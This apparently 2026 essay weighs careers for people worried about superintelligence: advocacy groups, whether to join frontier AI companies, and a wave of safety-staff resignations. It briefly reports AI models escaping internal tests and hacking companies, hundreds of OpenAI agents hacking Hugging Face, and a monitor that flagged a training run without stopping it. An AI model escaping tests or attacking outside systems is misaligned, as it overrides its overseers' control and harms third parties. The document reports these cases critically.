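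The two approaches overlap in practice, since ControlAI's main tool is a private meeting that ends with a request for public support. ControlAI has also become more demanding. Its *Superintelligent AI* now says that the way to prevent extinction is to prohibit developing superintelligent AI. Its Canadian statement calls for an international ban based on "trust but verify", according to AI Governance Tracker's *ControlAI Canada Campaign Statement on Superintelligent AI*.

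PauseAI relies more on volunteers and street protest. *Warum die Sorge vor KI nur wenige Menschen auf die Straße treibt* ("Why worry about AI brings so few people onto the streets"), a 2026 report in the German newspaper Walsroder Zeitung, profiles Benjamin Schmidt, who gave up a doctorate in bioinformatics to become a PauseAI activist.

Campaigners have tried to solve that problem by finding allies. PauseAI and ControlAI both endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which calls for humans to stay in charge of AI. So did the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders. These groups bring members and political experience, but many worry about AI for other reasons, such as jobs or children. A commenter on MIRI's update had warned that movements that grow by seeking converts usually drift from their original purpose. A broad coalition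 might settle for protections at work and lose interest in superintelligence.

A public campaign might also look partisan. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* called on Americans to walk out on 20 October 2026, and its partners included the Women's March, the Sunrise Movement and other progressive groups. ControlAI describes its American work as strictly non-partisan. A ban that only one party supports could disappear after the next election, so a campaigner who can talk to conservatives may be especially valuable.

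There is less evidence about quiet advice, partly because successful advisers often can't take credit in public. ControlAI's published figures therefore don't show that campaigning works better. Someone good at explaining technical details to officials would probably be more useful in a government office than at a protest, and writing memos would not use a gifted organiser's skills.

### The surge of attention in September 2026

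On 9 September 2026 a researcher resigned from Anthropic and warned in a post that AI could end humanity. The post had over 115 million views by the time Axios published *Scoop* (2026) that day. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that public attention to AI risk rose sharply over the following days, partly because company chiefs called for a slowdown.

The surge had been building for months. In July, AI models escaped from internal tests and hacked companies, and protests against data centres spread across the United States (Center for AI Safety, *AISN #78*). The day before the resignation, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported on bills in Britain and the United States to ban superintelligence.

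Politicians responded quickly. According to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, Senator Bernie Sanders was planning a briefing for members of both parties and a bill to ban superintelligence, and Senator Josh Hawley demanded answers from OpenAI about the July attack. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* reported in late September that the United States and China had begun a dialogue on AI, and in October that six AI companies had signed an accord with the White House.

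This weakens the claim that no government will ever consider a slowdown, but it is less clear that it shows that campaigning is a good career choice. The biggest prompts seem to have been a series of accidents and an AI researcher whose warning spread further than any other. Campaigners had already helped to make the idea of extinction familiar, and nobody can say how the public would have reacted without that work. But the researcher's influence suggests that technical experience can also be an asset in public debate.

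A post can reach an enormous audience without leading many people to act. Resistbot's petition to the US Senate, *Ban Artificial Superintelligence and Pause Advanced AI Development!*, opened the day after the resignation and cited the Anthropic warnings. It collected 645 signatures, though a single petition by a private citizen is a very rough measure of people's willingness to act.

The surge probably changed which skills are scarcest. When few politicians had heard of the risk, the urgent job was to tell them. But a senator who wants a ban needs a definition of superintelligence that a court can apply, a way to detect violations and an account of what other countries will do. MIRI has moved toward this kind of work, for instance with a memo, updated in October, that collects Chinese statements in favour of international cooperation on AI. People who can do this work are now more valuable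 because someone is more likely to use it.

Campaigners still have to keep attention on the subject until someone acts. In late November, Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (2026) quoted a congresswoman asking how many more engineers and scientists would have to warn Congress before it regulated the industry.

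## Should someone worried about superintelligence join a company building it?

Frontier AI companies employ many of the AI safety researchers, and they also build the systems those researchers worry about. Advisers disagree sharply about whether to work at one. The recommendation in 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) is "it's complicated". Joe Rogero, who works on communications at MIRI, wrote *So You Want to Work at a Frontier AI Lab* (2025) after several promising software engineers asked him about it. His answer is always no. A month later Holden Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic that year, told Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours that for many people such a company is the best place to work on the problem. In November 2025 Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic and published a long account of his reasons and doubts.

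### Three questions that people confuse

People disagree partly because they are answering different questions. They may be asking whether the company does more good than harm, whether a particular job there does, or whether it is wrong to take part even if the job does good overall.

An engineer who protects a careless company's models from theft may reduce the risk even if the world would be better off without the company. 80,000 Hours guesses that such security work is useful no matter how irresponsible the employer is, but that the value of a communications job depends on how good the company is for the world.

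Carlsmith thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, though he is less sure than he would like to be. He feels worse about the future when he imagines the industry without Anthropic, but says a fair comparison has to include what its staff would be doing instead. He doesn't think his decision depends on whether Anthropic does more good than harm. His first guess is that an employee strengthens whatever the employer is already doing, so a job at a harmful company is probably harmful. But some jobs are exceptions, and he thinks some safety researchers he knows are right to work at institutions he considers worse than Anthropic.

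Karnofsky mainly addresses whether it is permissible to work at such a company. He says many people find his job at Anthropic inherently unethical because they think of the AI race as something like littering, where everyone would be better off if like-minded people all refrained. He accepts that reasoning for littering, but he thinks too many AI developers don't believe in the risk, or don't care about it, and would carry on whatever he did. He expects that if Anthropic dropped out, its rivals would be delighted and would find it easier to recruit.

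This is a good reply to people who accuse him of abandoning a shared effort to slow down, but it doesn't address the complaint that billions of people never agreed to the risk. Carlsmith shares that complaint and writes that no private company should be able to impose such a danger on everyone alive. He still has a fairly strong intuition that some of the people he knows at AI companies are acting rightly, and he leaves the detailed ethics unsettled.

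### Why Carlsmith joined Anthropic

Carlsmith thinks there is at least a 10% chance that technology like Anthropic's will destroy humanity's whole future. He thinks Anthropic could play an important part in that, and that everyone who works there should face that possibility.

He also thinks that no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. The most promising plan he knows, which he spent much of a year working out, works only if the problem turns out not to require a big scientific advance, or if AI systems weaker than superintelligence can make that advance very quickly. They would have to do so while people struggled to check their work and companies and countries raced each other. He doesn't think the benefits of advanced AI justify this gamble. In his view, the only respectable reason to attempt superintelligence now is that someone else will build it anyway.

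He joined because he thought Anthropic might be where he could help most. He helps write the document that sets out how the company's Claude models should behave. The work raises philosophical questions that suit his training and will matter more as AI systems gain influence. After years of writing about AI development from a distance, he also wanted to see it firsthand, alongside the people most likely to put any safety plan into practice.

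Carlsmith raises the objection to his own choice that it may be easy to write a rule against taking over the world but very hard to build a system that obeys it. If so, a better document would do little about the danger he fears most. He has some sympathy with this objection but still considers the work worth trying.

His move may not be a good precedent for others. He had an unusual background for an unusual job, and he wasn't confident that he had chosen correctly. He said that if he left, it would most likely be because he had found something more useful to do elsewhere.

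### Access to models and colleagues

Safety researchers inside a frontier company can use stronger models, more computing power and better experimental equipment than most outsiders, and they can talk to the people who built the systems. Karnofsky thinks this matters more than it used to because the work has become concrete. He listed 39 projects he would like to see, such as training a model to deceive people and then testing whether researchers can detect the deception. A new recruit to a company's safety team, writing in *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, expected that working close to AI development would also make it easier to predict where it was going.

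Rogero credits Anthropic and Google DeepMind with landmark safety research, including much of the world's work on interpretability. But he says these companies put far more effort into making AI powerful than into making it safe, and will use any safety result that helps them make it more powerful. None of them has outlined a workable way to make smarter-than-human AI safe, and he doubts that one more researcher would improve the odds much. A researcher who did make a breakthrough might also have signed an agreement not to take it outside the company.

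One commenter on his essay suggested weighing a recruit's contribution inside the company against the harm to everyone outside it. In the commenter's example, Anthropic has a 20% chance of solving the safety problem, and nonprofit researchers have an 80% chance if given enough time. A recruit raises Anthropic's chance by 0.01 percentage points but also speeds up AI slightly, which leaves the nonprofits less time. The commenter said the recruit does net harm if this lowers the nonprofits' chance by as little as 0.0025 percentage points.

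The figure follows if either group's success would be enough and the two chances are independent. The recruit's contribution matters only in the 20% of cases where the nonprofits fail, so it adds 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002 points to the overall chance of success. The nonprofits' loss matters in the 80% of cases where Anthropic fails, so it subtracts 0.8 × 0.0025 = 0.002 points.

The answer depends heavily on the assumption about outsiders. If the nonprofits had only a 20% chance, the recruit's contribution would be worth 0.008 points, and the break-even loss would be four times as large. People who expect little from research outside the companies therefore have more reason to join one. Another commenter thought that anyone who believes a company can solve the problem at all should expect safety work there to do far more good than the speed-up does harm. That may be true, but nobody has measured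 either effect.

### Influence on company decisions

Karnofsky describes three ways a leading company can reduce risk outside the company itself. It can develop safety measures cheap enough for rivals to copy. It can attract recruits by being responsible, which pressures rivals to become more responsible too. And it can tell the world what its powerful models do.

Some evidence suggests that AI companies copy each other's safety policies. In 2023 Anthropic published a "responsible scaling policy", which ties safety precautions to how dangerous its models become. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar frameworks within about a year, and 80,000 Hours thinks Anthropic's policy influenced them. Employees can also change smaller decisions. According to 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?*, current OpenAI staff raised concerns about the company's political activities and received meaningful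 clarifications and commitments.

Rogero thinks it is too late for newcomers to slow the development of superhuman AI from inside an AI company. They would first have to reach a position of influence without coming to share the company's outlook, then push the whole organisation to act against its financial interests and survive the backlash. Many safety-focused people who were better placed to do this than any new recruit have left OpenAI.

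Karnofsky's favourite analogy, the campaign for cage-free eggs, shows what insiders can achieve and where they may get stuck. Open Philanthropy funded campaigners who asked grocers and fast-food chains to pledge to buy only cage-free eggs. Companies often agreed after a small protest because the change was cheap, and Karnofsky thinks perhaps half or more of the pledges have been kept. He calls it probably the foundation's most successful programme, and says campaigners succeeded by seeking improvements without insisting that the result be good.

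Reducing the risk may not be enough if the remaining danger is extinction. Karnofsky himself says the risk can't get really low without government rules that bind everyone. Carlsmith thinks Anthropic may one day need to leave the race, but he distrusts any plan that depends on it doing something that would badly damage its business.

Karnofsky's comments on stopping also offer little reassurance to an applicant who hopes the company would stop in time. Speaking for himself and not for Anthropic, he said no particular level of capability would settle whether to stop. He would want to stop if a system could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If the signs were unclear, he would ask whether stopping would persuade governments and rivals to act or just make them laugh. This is politically sensible, but it gives employees no clear threshold at which they could insist that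 the company stop.

A commenter on Carlsmith's essay said that many Anthropic employees seemed to agree with him about the danger, yet the company's official lobbying did not appear to reflect that view. The commenter suggested that staff press the policy team about this. That is reasonable to try, though someone who wants to change government policy could also work on it directly.

### Being there to raise the alarm

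AI companies are becoming more secretive and may use their strongest models internally before the public hears of them. It could be valuable to have worried people inside who would notice a sudden danger and report it.

Rogero likes the idea but expects it to fail for most recruits. Companies will probably restrict the most important information to senior staff, and some senior staff already say in private that they would speak out. An employee can also speak out only once, because managers can keep them away from sensitive work afterwards, even if the law prevents the company from firing them. That makes people wait for conclusive evidence, which may never come in a form that outsiders can understand.

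Events in September 2026 fit parts of this account better than others. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, helped set off that month's surge of public attention by resigning, without waiting for an AI system to attempt a takeover. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reported that key staff still at the company publicly endorsed his view, so at least some employees can warn people without leaving.

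Still, taking a job at the company to become a credible witness has serious drawbacks. Coxon's warning had its effect partly because few insiders had attracted such attention before, and the public may be less interested in the hundredth insider's warning. Someone who joins mainly to raise the alarm also has to do the company's work until they speak out.

### Skills and contacts

80,000 Hours considers these companies among the best places to learn about AI and to meet the people who will shape it. Former employees have used that experience elsewhere. Jade Leung, once OpenAI's governance lead, is now chief technology officer of the British government's AI Security Institute. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI policy researcher, founded the AI Futures Project and co-wrote the widely read scenario *AI 2027*.

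Rogero used to find this argument convincing, until a colleague pointed out how hard it is to get hired. Anyone who can get a research job at a frontier company can probably already do good research elsewhere. He also describes the companies as poor places to learn, with chaotic teams, high turnover and little mentoring.

He is probably right about research skills, at least for people strong enough to have the offer. He says less about knowledge that is hard to get elsewhere, such as how a company decides that a model is ready for release. That knowledge would be very useful to a regulator or an independent evaluator. But 80,000 Hours warns that employers who value independence may distrust someone who used to work at an AI company, especially if they still own shares in it.

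A stronger version of the argument supports taking a capabilities job for a few years to prepare for safety work. An anonymous adviser quoted by 80,000 Hours noted that about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2021. The adviser argued that one more capabilities researcher would add only a six-thousandth to the field, while the experience might make that person a leader in safety. But a strong engineer on the team that trains a leading model surely contributes more than the average conference author. 80,000 Hours is wary of this reasoning because people can use it to justify almost anything, but doesn't reject it entirely.

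### "Better me than someone careless"

If a worried engineer turns down a job, the company may hire someone who isn't worried. Rogero says this is a reason to join only if three things are true: the engineer won't be better than the other hire at making AI powerful, will be better at making it safe, and has no more useful option outside the company, such as policy work. He can believe the first, but wouldn't want humanity's future to depend on it. He doubts the second and flatly rejects the third.

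80,000 Hours doubts that the work would get done just as well without the candidate. A job offer is some evidence that the company expects this candidate to do the work better than the next one, which is bad if the work is harmful. High salaries and rapid hiring also suggest that these companies are short of talent, so an extra applicant probably increases the total amount of work done.

One reader of the review thought it had overlooked that a safety-conscious engineer in an ordinary product or research team might cooperate more with the safety staff, and complain to managers sooner, than an indifferent one. If that effect is large, worried people should apply even for jobs that advance capabilities, and should prefer the less responsible companies, where caution is scarcer. 80,000 Hours gives nearly the opposite advice, which is to choose a company that acknowledges the risk and has teams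 working on it. Its advice seems safer for most applicants, because a lone cautious engineer in an indifferent team has few allies and works full-time to help that team succeed.

### Speeding up the race

The main argument against joining is that most jobs at these companies bring superintelligence closer and leave everyone less time to prepare. Sales and recruitment jobs do this as well as research jobs, because commercial success pays for larger models. 80,000 Hours calls the argument very powerful. Rogero thinks helping with capabilities research would be one of the worst mistakes a person could make.

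Karnofsky replies that if everyone who shares his fears stayed away from AI companies and capabilities work, progress would probably slow only slightly, because the remaining developers would take the investment and much of the talent. Other things being equal, he would like AI to develop more slowly, but he thinks losing all the cautious people would make the outcome worse.

If he's right, one recruit hardly speeds up the race. But the same recruit may hardly make it safer either, so showing that the harm is small isn't enough to justify joining. Comparing the harm with the benefit does little to justify a job in sales. The comparison is most favourable to people who work directly on safety, because they have fewer colleagues and each additional person makes a larger proportional difference.

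Karnofsky's claim that developers mostly don't want to slow down also looks less certain than it did in July 2025. In September 2026 the heads of frontier companies called for a slowdown. That month Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, wrote that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety because the consequences of falling behind are too severe. This sounds more like the coordination problem Karnofsky rejects. Calling for a slowdown in public is easy, and some developers may race eagerly while others feel forced to. But if even a few leading companies would stop together, an employee who helps one of them compete can't justify the work as easily by saying that nobody else is willing to stop.

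80,000 Hours also mentions that the supply of computer chips may keep growing even if AI research slows. Developers could then make a sudden leap once research picked up again, leaving less time to study systems similar to the dangerous ones. So some delays may not help, although a delay that also restricted chips would avoid this problem.

The review guesses that, of the types of technical work, training larger models speeds up AI progress the most and adapting a model after its initial training speeds it up less. That distinction is a weaker guide now than it was in 2024, because developers have since made large gains by training existing models to reason and to carry out long tasks.

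### Safety work that helps to sell products

According to Rogero, companies rarely have to ask safety researchers to work on capabilities, because much of the safety research they choose to fund is useful for capabilities anyway. Training from human feedback is the usual example. He also cites "scalable oversight", in which AI systems help people supervise other AI systems, because it relies on building systems at least as good as human researchers before anyone knows how to make them safe. Developers can even use a test for dangerous abilities as a target for improving a product. The company can then use the safety work as an excuse to keep going without solving the hardest problems.

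An employee may also end up doing different work from what they expected. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* points out that managers can reassign safety staff to projects they did not agree to work on, and staff who refuse can lose their jobs. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies suggesting that applicants for risk-reducing roles try out for other roles.

A commenter on the 80,000 Hours review defended safety work that also advances capabilities. An honest model is both safer and more useful to customers than a deceptive one, and the commenter thought it would be silly if nobody worked on reducing deception because doing so also improves the product. The commenter could hardly think of any useful safety work that didn't advance capabilities at all, and suggested asking how much a project advances safety relative to capabilities. Keeping the results from AI companies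 wouldn't help much, the commenter argued, since the companies are the ones who need to use them.

Rogero's position is closer to this than it first appears. Replying to a critic, he wrote that he supports many forms of safety research, including many that he expects to fail, and that a lot of it should advance capabilities very little. He objects to doing the work at companies that will use whatever they can to build stronger systems. Before accepting a job, an applicant can ask what the team will work on in the coming year, who chooses its projects, and whether it may publish results that embarrass the company.

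### Colleagues, salaries and shares

People tend to adopt the views of those around them, and employees of an AI company spend their days with people who mostly believe in its work. Some of the experts 80,000 Hours asked advised against joining for that reason alone. They feared that a recruit would stop worrying without hearing a good argument for doing so.

Money adds to the pressure. One commenter on Carlsmith's essay put Anthropic's offers to mid-level engineers and researchers at about $550,000 a year. Much of the pay comes as shares, so an employee who persuades the company to delay a profitable model may lose money. Pay schemes that reward people for staying, which 80,000 Hours calls "golden handcuffs", can also make it hard to leave.

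Another commenter asked why Carlsmith would accept shares at all when his work might lead him to conclude that a model was unsafe. Carlsmith agreed that this was a real conflict of interest. He decided to accept the shares for the time being, partly so he could donate the proceeds, but also for his own security and freedom, and to help his family. He said he would try to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave or see the shares lose value.

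An Anthropic employee in the discussion said that their shares hardly affected their judgement, and that they had never noticed thinking about the shares when arguing for something costly to the company. Others replied that people don't always notice what influences them. The employee conceded that colleagues, status and the pleasure of being in the know biased them, and thought these mattered much more than the shares. This isn't very reassuring, since colleagues are harder to give up than shares.

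The same suspicion applies to sceptics of the companies. A commenter on Rogero's essay said that company researchers want to believe current methods will work because they have enjoyable, well-paid jobs. Someone replied that theoretical safety researchers also have enjoyable jobs, which depend on their theories being needed. That is fair, but company researchers have much more money at stake.

A reader of the 80,000 Hours review suggested that employees could donate at least the difference between their salary and what a safety nonprofit would pay, so they would know they hadn't talked themselves into the job for the money. Donating doesn't remove the influence of colleagues. To counter that, 80,000 Hours recommends keeping close friends outside the company who also care about the risks.

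### What employees may say in public

Carlsmith writes publicly about AI risk, so he negotiated terms before he started. He needs Anthropic's approval for writing about his work there. He can write freely about everything else, including AI, as long as he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He also keeps the communications staff informally aware of his plans. He said that if the job kept him from writing what he wanted, he would treat that as a strong reason to leave.

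His essay is good evidence that the terms allow a lot, since he writes that Anthropic might help to cause human extinction, and the company's communications staff saw the essay before he published it. But a well-known writer has more bargaining power than a graduate in a first job. Informal pressure, confidential information and a lack of time can also silence people who have permission to speak.

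Restrictions may last after the job ends. Until May 2024, OpenAI threatened departing staff with financial loss unless they signed agreements not to criticise the company or mention that the agreements existed. It stopped after a public outcry. Applicants therefore have reason to read the terms for leaving carefully before they join.

### Concentration of talent and apparent endorsement

Anthropic already employs many safety-minded people, and Carlsmith accepts that this concentration has drawbacks. These employees may come to think alike and become reluctant to criticise the company, and a single failure at Anthropic would affect much of the field. Some of them would also be more useful at organisations with fewer safety-minded people. He sees some benefit in having many like-minded colleagues, but mostly he accepts that he is making the concentration worse.

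Joining also affects people outside the company. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum wrote that so many effective altruists work at Anthropic that the movement no longer scrutinises the company properly and finds it hard to support campaigns for a pause. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, makes a similar charge about AI companies in general. The donations expected from Anthropic's shareholders will make these ties harder to loosen.

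This objection gets stronger with each person who joins, so the thousandth safety researcher could be right to stay away even if the first would have been wrong to. It also applies mainly to one company, so a researcher who accepts every argument for working inside the industry might still do more good at a rival with a smaller safety team, or at an independent evaluator.

A respected recruit also lends the company some of their reputation. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* argues that looking serious about safety helps companies recruit idealistic researchers, lobby politicians and win customers. Carlsmith tried to limit this effect by stating where he disagrees with Anthropic. He thinks he is more worried about AI systems escaping human control than the company's typical leader or employee, and that he might push harder for regulation. He also said he wouldn't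 feel obliged to defend the company, or to object publicly every time he disagreed with it.

Few people who hear that a leading thinker on AI risk has joined Anthropic will read thousands of words of qualifications. Signing a public statement is a simpler way to express a position. One commenter asked why Carlsmith hadn't signed the *Statement on Superintelligence*, as several employees of frontier companies had. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that development will be safe and strong public support for it. Carlsmith replied that he supports the right kind of global ban but wanted to think more about the condition of public support, and that he might still sign.

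### How 80,000 Hours changed its advice

For a review published in June 2023, 80,000 Hours asked 22 well-informed people whether someone who wants to prevent an AI catastrophe should be open to jobs that advance AI capabilities. The 11 who answered disagreed with one another. 80,000 Hours concluded that advancing capabilities was probably harmful overall, but that many of these jobs, especially junior ones, would do no harm and might do good. It was unsure whether taking such jobs was morally permissible, but guessed that it should sometimes recommend them anyway.

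A commenter said this was close to asking whether to work for a leading oil company, "including in non-renewables roles". A staff member replied that a careful AI project, unlike an oil company, might greatly reduce existential risk, and that it was less clear that AI progress was bad.

In May 2024, 80,000 Hours decided to revise the review because the events of the previous year had made it more concerned. OpenAI's board had fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, for alleged dishonesty, but he returned and replaced the board. Senior safety staff then resigned, reportedly because the company had not given their team the computing power it had publicly promised. The revised version, dated August 2024, drew on a third survey and separated safety jobs from other jobs much more clearly.

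| Subject | June 2023 | August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety, security and governance jobs | Many could mainly reduce risk | Some are probably among the most valuable jobs anywhere, and can help even if the company does harm |
| Capabilities jobs | Probably harmful overall, though many junior ones are not | Avoid, unless you strongly trust the company to be a force for good |
| Business jobs | A warning about marketing, commercialisation and fundraising | The same warning for most others too, including design, sales and operations |
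| Influence on the company | One of the main advantages | A bonus, but not a big reason to join |
| Which company | No firm view | Prefer one that acknowledges the risks; concerns about OpenAI and Meta |
| Career capital | Probably the main benefit early in a career | Still a major benefit, but with pressure to stay, limits on speech and possible loss of independence |

In September 2026, 80,000 Hours still dated the review's last substantial revision to August 2024, before most of the evidence about how these companies behave under the current level of competition. It has made smaller changes since that revision, such as adding OpenAI's 2025 dispute over nonprofit control and a link to Carlsmith's essay.

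The headline advice from 80,000 Hours has remained "it's complicated", but the details have become much simpler. It now tells readers to avoid the vast majority of jobs at companies building superintelligence by default, and to consider a small group of safety, security and governance jobs. One reader thought the summary made it too easy for people to decide they were an exception. The reader suggested telling people to err on the side of not joining, or saying that 95% of those who could get a job at one of these companies shouldn't take it.

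According to 80,000 Hours, people should consider a job at one of these companies if they understand the risks very well, think for themselves, are less sensitive than average to incentives and social pressure, and could afford to leave. But people are poor judges of how easily others influence them. Two readers who had stood up to managers in ordinary companies said it was frightening, even over bullying or pay, and doubted that most applicants knew what they were volunteering for. Past behaviour is probably a better guide than self-assessment, so applicants could ask themselves when they last opposed an employer to their own disadvantage.

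They could also apply elsewhere before deciding. Rogero and 80,000 Hours recommend several of the same alternatives, including METR and Apollo Research, which test AI systems for dangerous abilities, and the safety nonprofit Redwood Research. A researcher with offers from both a frontier company and one of these groups can ask which experiments they could run only with the company's models. If there are none, the strongest reason for joining the company no longer applies.

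## Should safety staff at those companies leave?

Someone who turns down a job at a frontier AI company gives up an opportunity, but safety staff who resign lose things they already have: access to unreleased models, influence over colleagues and managers, and usually any unvested shares, which the company has promised to give them only if they stay long enough. They keep what they learned, though confidentiality limits how they can use it. Leaving can't undo what they have already contributed to the race, so only the effects of their future work count.

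Safety staff can also draw attention to their concerns by resigning. A researcher who quits after seeing the work up close may make the news, whereas the public rarely hears about a candidate who declined an offer. People are more likely to believe a researcher who gave up a lot of money to leave, because few would do that for a belief they don't hold.

### From Coxon to Robinson

OpenAI had lost safety staff this way before. Its head of alignment, Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, complaining that safety had come second to "shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024). By August, Fortune (2024) was describing an exodus.

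Anthropic had mostly escaped such criticism until Jacob Coxon left in September 2026. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought OpenAI's staff hadn't grasped what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff had but were racing anyway because they trusted no rival to be as careful. "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners," he told Axios. He decided to leave the industry rather than change companies again, according to BNN Bloomberg's *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026).

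Kanchwala (2026) reported in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* that Coxon resigned two months before his stock would have vested. He could have waited and given the money to a safety charity, but then critics could have pointed to the payout. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026) ("An OpenAI veteran's resignation letter reveals the truth Altman least wants to admit"), quotes internet users who want everyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience to disclose how many shares they own and have sold.

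About two weeks before Coxon's warning, Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team to join METR, an independent evaluator. He had planned to explain his decision later, but Coxon's resignation made him want to say more right away. Benton thinks governments won't find the will to restrain AI development while nobody outside the companies can see what their strongest systems do. A company could lose control of its systems without the public knowing. At METR he hopes to show that independent checks are possible. He also wants companies to report accidents and near misses, disclose how fast their systems are improving, and let outsiders verify that they follow their own safety frameworks.

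METR had just investigated one such accident, in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In an essay that *The Atlantic* published on 3 October, David Robinson gave the attack as one of his reasons for leaving OpenAI. He had led transparency work on the safety team, according to *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏* ("OpenAI's veteran of twelve launches resigns in protest") adds that he led the drafting of the company's current Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks from its models. He also oversaw the safety reports for 12 model launches. On 10 September he was still advertising for an editor to work on safety transparency.

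Robinson objected to OpenAI's habit of releasing a system, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards. In a passage quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he wrote that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants, with enough layers of backup that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. In three and a half years, he had never met a colleague with practical experience of keeping aircraft or reactors safe. During one training run after the Hugging Face attack, a monitor raised the alarm but didn't stop the model, and nobody stopped it for two and a half hours.

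Robinson, who had spent years writing one company's internal rules, concluded that the pressure for safety would have to come from outside the companies. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its monitoring. Constantin's report mentions no new job for Robinson.

The day before the essay appeared, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist until July, argued that the public couldn't judge the dismissals without knowing what kind of information was involved, though he didn't think safety researchers should be free to disclose any technical secret they liked. The case may have nothing to do with Robinson's, but it is a warning to anyone who plans to stay and raise the alarm with evidence, since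 the most persuasive evidence is often confidential.

### Bengio's call to leave

In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (8 October 2026), Yoshua Bengio appealed to the researchers he had trained and those who had built on his work. Bengio, whose research helped create the methods behind today's AI, began by recounting how for years he had played down his colleagues' warnings because he couldn't face the idea that his life's work might do harm. He told himself that any catastrophic risk was remote and that other people would deal with it in time. ChatGPT changed his mind, and he has worked on reducing the risks since.

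Bengio argues that people who care about safety should take their skills to organisations that aren't in the AI race. He thinks safety work at the companies isn't slowing the race enough, and that it sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. Each American company says it has to get ahead of the others, and of China, because only it can be trusted with the technology. Bengio disagrees because he thinks no company and neither country is prepared to build it safely. He also doesn't expect adequate regulation in time, even though the companies ask for it.

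Bengio had recently seen that public agreement can mean little. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, he told diplomats in September that the companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks but offer no convincing technical solution. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic also spoke, and Bengio found their speeches very similar to his own. He compared the moment to 1946, when the United States offered to put the atomic bomb under international control. The plan collapsed within a year because neither side would leave the race first.

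Bengio says he isn't passing judgement on those who stay. He concedes that they have real reasons to stay, above all that they have "vastly more information and resources than the public does". He also has an interest in whether they leave. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit trying to build AI that won't scheme against people and will respect their safety instructions. He reports that Canada and Germany committed more than $200 million to this work in October 2026, and he tells readers that LawZero and groups like it lack time "and people like you".

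Even if Bengio is right that the companies' safety work doesn't slow the race, it may do some good. A safety researcher who makes the next model a little less dangerous has helped, however soon that model arrives. And if neither regulation nor conscience stops the companies, somebody will have to test and monitor what they build. LawZero's research also can't prevent a disaster unless it reaches those companies or outpaces them.

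His argument is much stronger for worried employees who make models more capable, because their leaving slows the company somewhat and gives LawZero some of the time it needs. When a safety researcher leaves, the race may go on at the same speed with fewer people watching for danger. Coxon and Shaya Zarkesh, who explained in November why he had left Anthropic, both worked on training models, so their decisions are poor precedents for safety staff.

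### What Zarkesh noticed after leaving

Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, worked on training models to operate computers, and rose to lead a team that built tools for other researchers. He left around the end of August 2026, partly because he no longer felt confident that the world was better off with Anthropic in it. Over the next three months, he had hundreds of conversations with employees of other AI companies, safety researchers and journalists, and in late November he published his reasons for leaving.

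In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) argues that Anthropic's good intentions have helped to speed up the race. Staff who believe the company is more likely than its rivals to do good have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, which makes each compromise that does so easier to justify. At first Anthropic was unsure whether to do capabilities research at all. Later it aimed to stay near the frontier without pushing it forward. Now, he writes, it considers advancing towards recursive self-improvement desirable.

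This reasoning depends on a low opinion of the competition, because Anthropic's staff would find it harder to defend their own speed if they viewed their rivals more charitably. Zarkesh fears that this gives Anthropic an incentive to think badly of OpenAI and of China, which makes cooperation harder. He cites OpenAI's recent disclosure of its models' perplexity losses as an example of goodwill that Anthropic might be slow to recognise. These figures measure how well a model predicts text, and companies usually keep them private because they reveal how fast a new generation is improving. Zarkesh admits that OpenAI may favour a slowdown based on such figures because it would suit OpenAI.

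Zarkesh didn't fully recognize his own motivated reasoning until he had left Anthropic, even though he was already questioning its effect on the world. Bengio describes his own career in much the same way. Both accounts suggest that employees can't simply trust their sense that they are doing good. But people who leave can deceive themselves too, because it is comforting to conclude that the job they gave up was harmful. Zarkesh's certainty grew during months when he no longer spent every day with people who disagreed.

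### The people who stayed

The best-known response to Coxon from inside Anthropic came from Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work and had been Benton's manager. "Jacob is correct here," he wrote, and he put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Hubinger also said Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan. Nolan specifies that Hubinger meant a plan for aligning superintelligence and didn't think the company was clearly on track to get one.

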